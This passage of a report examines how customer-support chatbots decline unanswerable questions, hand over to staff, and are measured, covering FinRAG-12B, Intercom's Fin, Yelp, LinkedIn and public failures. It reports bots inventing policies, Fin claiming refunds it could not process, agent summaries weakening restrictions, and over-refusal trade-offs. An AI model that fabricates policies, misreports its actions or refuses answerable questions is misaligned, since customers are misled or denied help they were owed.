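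Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, describe such training for a banking model based on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. To teach the model to decline, they paired questions from real banking conversations with passages that were on the right subject but lacked the answer. The correct reply in each case was "I don't know".

The researchers varied the proportion of these unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points. With too few, the model kept inventing plausible answers. Above 26%, it refused many questions that it could have answered. They settled on 22%, which matches the ratio of unanswerable examples (17,795) to all others (80,853) in the training set. Unanswerable examples made up 18% of the whole set, so a team that raised them to 22% of the whole would add about 5,000 more than the researchers did.

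They tested the result on 258 questions from three financial institutions, each with five passages. Some questions had no answer in the passages. Language models graded the quality of the answers and citations. The last column shows how often each tested model declined to answer.

| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |
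| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |

The untuned model beat FinRAG-12B on two of the four measures, F1 and citation score. F1 combines the share of answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions that received an answer. As the researchers describe it, F1 covers only answerable questions. This favours a model that almost always answers, since inventing an answer to an unanswerable question would not lower its score. The researchers attribute the untuned model's higher citation score to its tendency to cite many passages, relevant or not. That explanation is less convincing, because the judge was told to score how appropriate the citations were.

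Katerenchuk and colleagues call the untuned model's 4.3% refusal rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's 20.2% excessive, and present their own model's 12.0% as the right balance. That judgment depends on how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, which they do not report, but another of their experiments gives a minimum. A version trained on all the data at once declined 46.5% of the questions, about 120, and 39% of those refusals were correct. At least 47 questions, or 18% of the test, therefore had no answer in the passages. FinRAG-12B declined only about 31 questions, so it must have answered at least 16 that it should have declined. GPT-4.1 declined about 52, which is closer to the right number, though its lower F1 suggests that some of those refusals were wrong.

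The same experiment showed that the order of training mattered. When the researchers trained the model first on general financial questions and then on bank customers' questions, including unanswerable ones, it declined 13.2% of the test questions. Even then, only 56% of its refusals were correct, and the other 44% were for questions that could have been answered.

More than 40 financial institutions now use FinRAG-12B. The researchers report that it raised the resolution rate from 77.4% to 84.5%, but they measured this at only one institution, a large US credit union. They sampled 3,297 customer questions from seven months of 2025, some answered by the old model and some by FinRAG-12B, with the same articles and search. They don't mention assigning customers at random, so this was probably not an A/B test. The old model was also smaller and of a different make, so we can't tell how much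 the training to decline contributed to the gain, or how GPT-4.1 would have done. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Judging the passages before writing

A company that trains a model to decline has to repeat the training when the model changes. The alternative is to check the retrieved passages separately before the bot writes anything. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. A passage stating that Ali lives in Paris is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but it is enough when combined with a passage mentioning that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Likewise, two articles giving different refund periods for Europe and America are insufficient until the bot knows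 where the customer lives, so it should ask.

The definition does not require the information to be true, so an outdated article can pass the check.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort test questions and found that models declined less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% and 18.6%. Part of that drop was appropriate because many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

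The models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages, partly from memory and partly by guessing. Declining all of these questions would have lost those correct answers, so the researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and let the developer choose how often the system answered. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%. Lucky guesses about a company's own policies are less useful in customer support, so a support bot's developer has good reason to give the sufficiency label more weight.

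Asking a large model to judge every set of passages takes time and money. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a cheaper check that runs in 36.5 milliseconds. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set, the check ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when asked directly.

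When the researchers placed the check in front of their 12 models, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of answerable questions they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. If 800 of every 1,000 customers asked something answerable, the check would stop about 25 bad answers and 62 answers to questions that the passages covered. Some of those 62 would have been wrong anyway, but the check would still cause roughly two needless refusals for each bad answer it stopped.

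They also found that a program that merely counts shared words could pick out unanswerable questions 99.3% of the time when the questions were about unrelated subjects. When people wrote unanswerable questions about the passage itself, the same program succeeded 57.3% of the time, little better than guessing. A company should therefore test its bot's ability to decline with questions that its articles nearly answer, such as whether the basic plan includes phone support when the article covers only the premium plan.

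A check can also identify missing information. *S2G-RAG* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, listing what is missing. Under this prompt, the model must judge the passages insufficient if they lack the needed information, even when it could answer without them. A support bot could search for a missing item, ask the customer for it, or pass it to a support worker.

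### What an error costs

A developer can make any of these methods more or less cautious. In the tests, systems that make fewer errors also turn away more people they could have helped. The figures below are invented but follow that pattern. They assume that 1,000 customers write in and that the articles answer 800 of their questions.

Under the lax setting, the bot answers 780 of the 800 answerable questions, 20 of them wrongly, and hands over the other 20. It also answers 120 of the 200 unanswerable questions, all wrongly. Under the middling setting, it answers 730 of the answerable questions, ten of them wrongly, and 40 of the unanswerable ones. Under the strict setting, it answers 565 of the answerable questions, five of them wrongly, and five of the unanswerable ones. Each handover costs the company $5 in staff time, and the last three columns show the total cost if a wrong answer costs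 $5, $15 or $50.

| Setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Handovers | Error costs $5 | Error costs $15 | Error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 760 | 140 | 100 | $1,200 | $2,600 | $7,500 |
| Middling | 720 | 50 | 230 | $1,400 | $1,900 | $3,650 |
| Strict | 560 | 10 | 430 | $2,200 | $2,300 | $2,650 |

The lax setting is cheapest when an error costs $5, the middle one at $15 and the strict one at $50. Moving from lax to middle adds 130 handovers, which cost $650, and avoids 90 wrong answers, so it saves money if an error costs more than about $7. Moving from middle to strict adds 200 handovers and avoids 40 wrong answers, so it saves money only if an error costs more than $25. A bot that always made the right choice would answer 800 questions and hand over 200, which would cost $1,000. Better articles, search and models bring a bot closer to that figure, while changing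 the setting only trades wrong answers for unnecessary handovers, or the reverse.

The lax setting also keeps 900 conversations away from staff, compared with 570 for the strict one. A company that looks only at its resolution rate could prefer the lax setting even though it misinforms the most customers.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the rule for a single question. If a handover costs h, a wrong answer costs w and the bot is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)·w on average. Handing over is cheaper when that exceeds h, which happens when:

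p < 1 − h/w

If a handover costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $15, the bot should hand over when it is less than 67% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs $50, the threshold rises to 90%. A company can set different thresholds for different topics, since a mistaken refund promise costs more than a wrong menu name.

Models do not apply this rule by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was. GPT-5-mini handed over half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Swapping one model for the other could therefore sharply change how often a bot hands over, even if its instructions stayed the same.

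GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as a handover and given more time to reason. A small open model trained on worked calculations of this trade-off chose correctly almost every time, but its score fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, because it made up a figure. A support bot has no such figure for a customer's question, so its developer has to estimate one by grading past answers and comparing the grades with whatever score the bot produces, such as the one from the sufficiency check.

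### When to bring in a person

Missing information is only one reason for a handover. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin hands over at once when a customer clearly asks for a human. It offers a handover when the customer is angry or repeats the same point over three turns, though it may first try to solve an angry customer's problem. If a second trigger comes right after an offer, Fin hands over without offering again. Companies can add rules based on data, such as an order above a certain value, or write instructions in plain language.

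In most conversations, a separate model decides whether to hand over to a human. Fin's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (2025) describes how Intercom trained this model on 4 million examples to choose whether to hand over, offer to hand over, or let Fin answer, and to record the reason. Intercom reports that the model is over 98% accurate on the 90% of cases it handles, and a larger language model handles the rest. In an A/B test, it cut the delay by half a second and raised the resolution rate. Handing over less often tends to raise that rate whether or not customers get what they need, but the number of customer-confirmed resolutions also rose, which is more reassuring.

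Intercom advises companies to keep their handover rules narrow. Most customers accept an offer of a human even when Fin could have solved the problem, so a rule such as "escalate if the customer is upset" adds a lot of work for staff. Intercom earns money from each resolution, so it has its own reason to discourage handovers.

Evidence from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba suggests that waiting has a drawback too. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied an August 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 647 support workers either to supervise an AI agent on standard questions or to work without it. They compared the 11,069 chats the agent took with similar chats that the other group had handled from start to finish.

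When the software handed over because a problem was beyond the agent, chats took 19.1% longer, but customers' ratings and the rate of repeat contact were about the same as with a human throughout. When it handed over because the customer was frustrated, chats took 40.8% longer, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back about the same problem was six percentage points higher. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, did better, with ratings 0.52 points lower and no rise in repeat contact.

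Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. They suggest that workers saw little hope of rescuing a conversation that had already gone wrong. However, the experiment did not randomly assign the moment of handover, and customers who became angry may have started with harder problems. The finding supports offering a human at the first sign of trouble more strongly than any particular handover rule.

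Fin also has an option between answering and handing over. When its confidence is below a threshold that the company sets, it can show its draft to a support worker, who corrects or approves it before Fin sends it. The company also chooses what happens if nobody responds in time. One option is to send the draft anyway, which defeats the purpose of the review for the topics that need it most.

### What the support worker needs

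A customer who has explained a problem to a bot should not have to explain it again. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes passing on the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when the bot stopped, and why it stopped. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) adds the next action and any policy limits that apply. For a version of the headphones question that the articles do not settle, such a note might read as follows.

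| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund for headphones delivered 41 days ago |
| Details from the customer | They stopped working after a fall |
| What the articles allow | Refund after 30 days only for faulty items; repair or replacement of faulty headphones for two years |
| What the bot told the customer | Both rules, with no promise of a refund |
| Reason for the handover | No article covers damage from a fall |
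| Next step | Decide whether this counts as a fault |

The fourth line is easy to forget. If the bot has already promised something, the worker needs to know before replying.

The reason for the handover is also useful after the conversation ends. CHAP notes that a high rate of declining can be a sign of unclear policies or a badly chosen threshold, as well as missing articles.

By default, Fin summarises the conversation in an internal note for the support team, according to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*. A summary saves reading time but can lose a condition. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs between AI agents in which the first agent had recorded a restriction that should have stopped the work. Some summaries dropped details or weakened the restriction to a caution. In one test, the summary left an unresolved approval for the next agent to sort out. A model that audited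 these handoffs found lost information in 28.3% of cases, compared with none when the original record was passed on unchanged. A human reader might notice a gap that an AI agent would miss, but only with the original conversation available, so the note should come with the full transcript.

A worker who receives this information may not take it in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found that the documentation for Fin, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce describes sending the worker a history or a summary, but no check that the worker has understood it. A company can roughly gauge the problem by sampling conversations after a handover and counting how often the worker asks for something the customer had already told the bot.

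## Measuring reliability and answer quality in live service

A company that has built a support bot needs to know how often it works. "Works" can mean that the search found the right passages, that the passages support the answer, that the answer is true, that the conversation ended without a human agent, or that the customer was pleased. Companies often quote a figure for one of these as if it measured the others too.

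Suppose the shop in the refund example stops refunding late returns and starts repairing faulty items instead, but nobody updates the returns article. A customer whose headphones failed after 41 days asks for a refund. The bot finds the returns article and replies that the shop refunds faulty items even after 30 days. The customer writes "Great, thanks!" and gives the chat five stars. A week later the warehouse refuses the refund.

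| Question | Measure | This conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find the right passages? | Recall@k, on questions whose relevant passages staff have marked | Yes |
| Do the passages support the answer? | Share of answers in which the passages support every factual statement | Yes |
| Is the answer true? | Share of answers that match what the company actually does, graded by someone who knows the current policy | No |
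| Did the bot resolve the conversation? | Resolution rate, under a stated counting rule | Yes, the customer confirmed it |
| Was the customer satisfied? | Share of survey replies that give 4 or 5 out of 5, often called CSAT | Yes, at the time |

The bot passes four of the five tests but has misinformed the customer. If the article had been up to date and the bot had correctly refused the refund, the customer might still have given it one star. A bot that found no article and guessed the refund period from its training might have been right by luck. A company that tracks all five measures can tell where to look for the fault. Low recall suggests a problem with the search, and an answer that is supported by the article but false suggests a problem with the article.

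### Test questions from real conversations

A company can measure recall, support and truth before any customer sees a new version of its bot. Intercom, which renamed itself Fin after its bot in 2026, calls this a backtest. It replays a few thousand past conversations through the current and proposed versions with identical inputs, so any consistent difference between the two sets of answers comes from the change. Someone can then compare the old and new answers to each question.

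A company making its own test set should draw questions at random from recent conversations, because support managers are poor at guessing how customers phrase things, as Reid's team found with Resolution Bot. A random sample will contain few questions on rare topics where mistakes are expensive, such as cancelled contracts, so it is worth adding some. The set also needs questions that the articles nearly answer, to test whether the bot declines them. For each question, staff record the right answer and the passages that contain it, or that the bot should decline. They should take the right answer from the policy itself, because if they copy it from the article the bot retrieved, the test can't detect that the article is out of date. When the live bot fails in a new way, Fin's team adds the case to the next backtest.

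A model may answer the same question differently the next time, so asking it once isn't enough. In tests of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI described, Intercom ran each task five times and counted it as complete only if all five runs succeeded. If the runs are independent, a bot that gets a task right 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. This stricter test is more useful to a company whose customers ask the same question hundreds of times a week.

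Replays can't show how customers would react to a new answer, because the customer's next message in the record was a response to the old one.

### Checking the judge against people

Fin's team first reads a sample of the replayed answers to find faults that nobody thought to test for. A person can read a few hundred. For larger numbers, the team uses LLM judges, language models that grade another model's answers, which can grade a whole backtest in under an hour. The judges check whether the sources support the answer, whether Fin followed the company's instructions, and whether it handed the conversation over when it should have.

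In 2024 the team behind Fin held back a release after a judge found significantly more unsupported statements in its answers. Fin had been writing answers from a summary of the customer's problem, and the new version used the whole conversation instead. With more context, Fin behaved more like a human support worker and told customers that it had processed their refunds, which it could not do at the time. Pedro Tabacof, a machine-learning scientist at the company, said on the podcast The Experimentation Edge that positive feedback still rose a great deal in the same experiment. The team spent about two months on prompts and further tests, and Tabacof estimated that the released version kept perhaps half of the gain in positive feedback, with no increase in hallucinations.

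Judges also make mistakes, and the same judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Fin's team combines judges built on models from different developers, relies more on averages than on single verdicts, and occasionally has people label a sample. One of these checks showed that the judges of instruction-following were too strict, which had been leading the team to reject good changes.

The people who do the labelling should not see the judge's verdicts first. Nor is the rate of agreement between them a good test. If 2% of answers contain an unsupported statement, a judge that approves everything agrees with careful staff 98% of the time. It is better to measure two rates, the share of bad answers that the judge flags (s) and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags (f). If the judge flags a share q of all answers, the true share of bad ones is about:

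(q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 3% of good ones, and it flagged 5% of last week's answers, the true rate of bad answers is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, and reporting 5% would almost double the true rate. Estimating the share of bad answers the judge catches requires many known bad answers. At this rate, a random sample of 500 answers would contain only about 13, which is too few.

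### What surveys miss

Most customers don't answer satisfaction surveys. According to Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, companies using Intercom's survey sent it after 39% of conversations and 21% of those customers replied, so they had a score for 8% of conversations. Fin instead uses a language model to score every transcript from 1 to 5, based on whether the problem was solved, how the customer seemed to feel, and the quality of the service.

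Across 53 companies, the model's scores for conversations handled by people were 10% lower than the survey scores. Conversations with a survey reply also scored 13% higher than those without one, which suggests that pleased customers are more likely to reply. For conversations handled entirely by Fin, the model's scores were higher than the customers'. Fin attributes this to people marking bots down, and cites an outside study in which participants were less satisfied with a chatbot than with a human, whether the outcome was good or bad, because the chatbot seemed less empathetic. Another possible explanation is that the scoring model, which is a language model like the bot, might rate a fluent, polite reply higher than a customer who is still locked out of an account would. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

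To validate the score, experienced support staff graded 2,000 conversations by hand, and the model's F-score against their grades was 0.8. An F-score combines precision (P), the share of the model's positive verdicts that are correct, with recall (R), the share of true positives that it finds:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Fin considers any score above 0.7 strong, but whether it is depends on which conversations count as positives. If good conversations are the positives and make up 75% of the total, a model that called every conversation good would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.86. Fin doesn't report what share of conversations were good or whether it counted good or bad ones as positives.

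The score is more convincing as a way to find conversations worth reading. One of Fin's reports lists conversations that the bot resolved but that scored badly, which staff would otherwise have no reason to open. The report would still miss the customer with the headphones, since nothing in that transcript looks wrong.

### When an A/B test is needed

Only a live test can show how customers respond to a change, and comparing one month with the next is a poor substitute. At Intercom, for example, replies are slower at peak hours, but different people write in then, with different questions. To isolate the effect of speed, the company slowed Fin down in a small share of conversations. As expected, more customers left without needing a human, but positive feedback also rose slightly, which surprised the company. Tabacof, whose manager made him repeat the experiment, guesses that a short delay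 makes the bot seem to be working on the problem. Intercom made Fin faster anyway, partly because a slow bot looks bad in a sales demonstration. When it tests a change that also speeds up replies, it now often adds a third group of customers who get the change at the old speed.

The number of conversations limits what a company can learn from such a test. For a resolution rate p, and a difference d that the company wants to be able to detect, each of the two groups needs roughly this many conversations:

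n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. With p at 70%, a five-point difference takes about 1,300 conversations per group, a two-point difference 8,400 and a one-point difference 33,600. A company with 10,000 conversations a month could detect the five-point difference in just over a week but would need almost seven months for the one-point difference. Fin can collect millions of conversations in a few days, while smaller companies have to rely more on replays and reading.

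Fin's team chooses a test's length and main measure before it starts, and runs tests in whole weeks because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's. With 12 independent measures and a 5% significance threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. The team therefore uses a stricter threshold, and sometimes repeats a test that has already succeeded.

Tabacof guesses that 20% to 30% of the company's experiments end with the new version going live. An experienced team thought all the ideas tested were worth trying, so a company that releases every plausible change without testing it is probably releasing many that do nothing and some that do harm.

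An A/B test can't measure whether answers are true either. Fin's team will not knowingly release a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases hallucinations. It has also held back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate because the judges found that handovers to staff were worse.

### What counts as a resolution

The rule matters because Intercom charges for each resolution as well as reporting the rate. It counts a confirmed resolution when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks", and an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Greetings do not count, and neither does a conversation in which Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution from the count and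 the bill, even in a later billing period.

Intercom counts an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves, unless Fin noticed the frustration and handed over the conversation. It can also count one when a customer asks for a human. Some companies set Fin to collect details before a handover, and if the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom still records a resolution. The same can happen when a support worker steps in. In 2025, bosbeest, a user of Intercom's community forum, complained that staff had corrected Fin's wrong answers before the customer could ask for a person, and that Intercom had counted these conversations as assumed resolutions.

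The deduction also leaves out customers who return through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a forum user noted that it catches people who reopen the same chat but not those who email three days later. Another user, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), argued that even a confirmed resolution can be wrong, because the customer may discover that the answer doesn't work only after trying it. Both asked for a measure of repeat contact, the share of customers who write or call again about the same problem within, say, two weeks. A company can calculate this if it can match customers across chat, email and phone.

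Nobody outside a company can say what share of its assumed resolutions are real. One deployer wrote in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) that many of theirs were unresolved, mostly on complex or personal questions. Another guessed in *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?* that at least a third of theirs were correct answers that customers hadn't bothered to confirm. Both are impressions from reading their own conversations, and the true share will vary with the questions a company gets.

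Other vendors count resolutions differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* says a messaging conversation counts as resolved only after 72 hours without activity, and only if an AI check finds that the reply was relevant. This is stricter than counting every customer who leaves without saying more, but a relevant reply can still be false. Buyers can't compare Zendesk's resolution rate with Fin's unless they recount both under one rule.

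Fin's resolution rate covers only the conversations it handles. If a company lets Fin handle half of its conversations, a rate of 76% means Fin resolves 38% of the total.

Tabacof accepts that nobody can measure real resolutions exactly, and he worries that the resolution rate stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company can raise the rate by making it harder to reach a human, but this lowers customer satisfaction. So Fin's team checks the rate against customer feedback, satisfaction and confirmed resolutions, which it values more than assumed ones.

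### Wrong answers in 10,000 conversations

A support worker who gives a wrong answer may hear about it from the customer or a colleague. When a customer believes a bot's wrong answer, the error goes unseen and becomes part of what Traynor described to Asplund as "dark matter". The invented figures below, for a bot that handles 10,000 conversations, show how a good resolution rate can hide such answers.

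| What happened | Conversations | Counted as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, and the customer confirmed it | 2,000 | Yes |
| Right answer, and the customer left | 4,800 | Yes |
| Unhelpful answer, and the customer gave up | 500 | Yes |
| Wrong answer, and the customer believed it | 300 | Yes |
| Handover, or no answer | 2,400 | No |

The company reports a resolution rate of 76%, although the bot resolved only 68%. Suppose 60 of the 300 misinformed customers discover the mistake and contact the company again, half of them in the original chat. Intercom's rule would deduct those 30, lowering the rate to 75.7%. The other 30 are counted as new problems, and 240 customers never come back. Some of those 240 have lost a refund they were owed, and others are relying on a promise the company won't keep.

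Surveys would reveal few of these errors. At 8% coverage, about 24 of the 300 would have left a score, and people who believe an answer tend to score it well. A judge that compares answers with the retrieved passages would catch invented claims but not errors copied from an outdated article.

To find these errors, someone who knows the policies has to check a random sample of the conversations counted as resolved. Checking 400 of the 7,600 would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The reviewer would expect to find about 16 wrong answers, an error rate of 4%, give or take two points. That margin is wide, but it would distinguish this bot from one with the 99.9% accuracy that Intercom advertised in 2024. A bot that accurate would have given about eight wrong answers in all 7,600 conversations.

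### Fin's resolution rate from 2023 to 2026

Fin has the longest public record of any bot discussed here, and the company that sells it supplied every figure. The figures come from Intercom's 2025 keynote, *The next leap forward for Fin*; its launch pages, *Fin, the breakthrough AI agent for customer service, keeps getting better* and *Meet Fin 2*; and a post from early 2026. The latest figure is from Salesforce (2026), which announced in September 2026 that it had completed its purchase of the company.

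| Date | Average resolution rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, at launch | 23%, or around 30% | Intercom and Fin, respectively |
| 2024, before Fin 2 | 41% | Intercom |
| October 2024, Fin 2 | 51% | Intercom |
| Autumn 2025, Fin 3 | 66% | Intercom |
| Early 2026 | 67% | Intercom |
| September 2026 | 76% | Salesforce |

The company's accounts of Fin's initial resolution rate differ by about seven points. According to the keynote, Fin reached 52% within its first year, but the company was advertising 51% in October 2024, 19 months after launch. Its early marketing was more optimistic than either account. In *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?* (2023), a customer who had just started a trial in July 2023 quoted the website's promise to resolve 50% of questions and asked whether that was the average.

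The upward trend is probably real, since Fin's team confirmed many of the improvements in A/B tests, and satisfaction rose from 57% to 75% over the same period. But the averages cover a changing group of companies. Fin went from a limited trial to thousands of customers, began carrying out tasks such as refunds, and took on harder questions. Many companies also improved their articles. Some of these changes would raise the average and others would lower it, so the 46 to 53 points reflect changes in both the product and its customers.

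### LinkedIn and Yelp

LinkedIn has described a system that searches past support tickets. Ordinary retrieval treats tickets as plain text and cuts them into passages, which can separate a problem from its solution. LinkedIn's system stores them as a knowledge graph, a network that preserves each ticket's structure and its links to related tickets. The system identifies what a question is about and retrieves the relevant part of the graph, which a language model uses to write an answer.

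On LinkedIn's own test data, the system beat the baseline by 77.6% on mean reciprocal rank. This measure scores each question 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. In service, the system cut the median time to resolve an issue by 28.6%. That is good evidence of faster service, but it doesn't measure whether the solutions were right or how long the slowest cases took. LinkedIn's newer support bot, which raised the share of questions customers settled without staff by nine percentage points, was evaluated with a stronger design, a randomized test.

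Yelp, the business-review site, replaced an older kind of bot, in which customers either worked through a two-step menu or typed a question that the software compared with a fixed list of phrases. A language model now sorts each request into one of five groups. The bot answers general questions using retrieval-augmented generation, brings up the customer's account details for billing questions, and directs refund requests to a form. For cancellations and disputes about reviews, which carry more legal or financial risk, it sends prewritten text.

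Yelp has only about 370 support articles, each short and on one subject, so it does not split them. It embeds each article's title, summary and headings separately, because embedding a whole article diluted the phrase that mattered. It then gives the language model up to five complete articles. On Yelp's test questions, recall@5 was about 94%. The language model often invented links, so the software now checks that every link in a reply comes from one of the retrieved articles.

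In an A/B test, Yelp's new bot doubled the resolution rate. Yelp doesn't give the rates or say how it counts a resolution, so the rise could be from 10% to 20% or from 35% to 70%. The test also compared two whole systems. The old bot failed whenever a customer's wording didn't match its list, so any model that could understand freely typed questions would have produced some of the gain.

### Grounding or the better model?

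The cleanest live experiment would give two groups of customers the same model, with access to the company's articles for only one group. Yelp, LinkedIn and Intercom do not report such a test. A good reason not to run one is that a bot without access to the refund policy could give real customers a made-up policy.

In offline tests by Wu and colleagues, giving GPT-3.5 a correct passage raised its accuracy by 53.5 points. Replacing it with GPT-4o, also given the passage, added another 6.2. Every question in that comparison came with the right passage, and under those conditions supplying the text mattered much more than the choice between the two models. When the passages lacked the answer, the GPT-3.5 model that Chen and colleagues tested declined less than half the time. Intercom gave that same fault as its reason for waiting for GPT-4, which was more likely to say when the answer was missing.

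Live results since then show that the model still matters once retrieval is in place. One gaming company saw a seven-point rise after moving to Apex, which Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* calls the largest jump from any single improvement to date. In the broader comparison reported by VentureBeat, however, Apex led the general models by only 2 to 3.5 points. FinRAG-12B, the banking model, also gained about seven points over its predecessor, though that comparison probably did not use random assignment.

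Gains of that size are small beside a rise of 46 points or more. Fortune attributed Fin's 51% average in 2024 to the switch to Claude, but Fin's own team says no single release explains the long rise, and Reid credits most of it to better search, reranking and question rewriting. Adding content can also have a large effect. In the forum discussion with bosbeest, another user reported that confirmed resolutions went from 15% to almost 30% soon after they let Fin draw on past conversations, though this is one company's recollection, with no control group.

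There is fairly strong evidence that a model can't reliably answer company-specific questions without the company's text. The evidence that retrieval raised resolution rates is weaker, because search, models, content and features improved at the same time. A company can better estimate how much retrieval and the model each contribute to its own bot's answers by running an older and a newer model on its test set, each with and without the articles, and having staff grade the four sets of answers. The test set should include plenty of questions that the articles don't settle, because the two models are likely to differ most on those.

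## Wrong answers given to customers: causes and responsibility

Most of a bot's wrong answers stay in its logs, and the few that become public usually do so because a customer kept a screenshot, a reporter tested the bot or a consumer group went to court. These cases show the consequences an error can have and who had to put it right, but not how often bots are wrong. They are weaker evidence about retrieval, because of the six systems described here, only Google's definitely searched for text before answering, and it is not a support bot.

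### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the trip. The exchange is described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

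Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund. A year later the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because of two C$10 errors in the tribunal's arithmetic, since its own figures give C$670.88.

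Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may have sent text that a person had written in advance, as Intercom's Resolution Bot did. The case is therefore not evidence for or against retrieval.

### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025 users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Some wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied with an email that, according to eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a bot. Fortune reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others complained about the lack of transparency.

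Cursor co-founder Michael Truell denied on Reddit that the policy existed and apologised. He blamed the logouts on a bug in how the software managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* qualifies much of this with "reportedly" and "allegedly", and the Reddit post that quoted the email is gone. Truell's admission is enough to establish that the policy did not exist, but the number of cancellations is unknown.

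It is also unclear whether Sam searched any articles. If it did, it could not have found a correct one about the device limit, because there was no limit. The bot should have told customers that it had no explanation and passed them to a person.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners check its rules. In early 2024, reporters at The Markup and THE CITY found that some of its answers would have led businesses to break the law. Quartz quotes one reply to the reporters: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Refusing such tenants has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions, according to the city's own website. The bot also told users that businesses could take a cut of employees' tips and refuse cash, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

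New York City kept its chatbot running. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes how officials improved some answers, added warnings and appeared to limit the questions it would take. The bot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February.

The city originally promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY (2024), and a later notice told users to check answers against the links provided. Both suggest that the bot used retrieval but do not confirm it. If the bot did search those pages, the housing rule may have been missing from them, since it appeared on the city's website but not necessarily in the business section. The minimum wage is less likely to have been missing, since any guide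 for employers should include it.

### Three disputes from 2026

BMW Toronto, a car dealership, used a chatbot called Quinn to negotiate by text message. When a customer asked about selling back a 2021 BMW X3, Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what the customer still owed on the car, and booked an appointment. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee noticed and withdrew the offer, explaining that the bot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. It is unclear how Quinn obtained the figure or whether it used retrieval.

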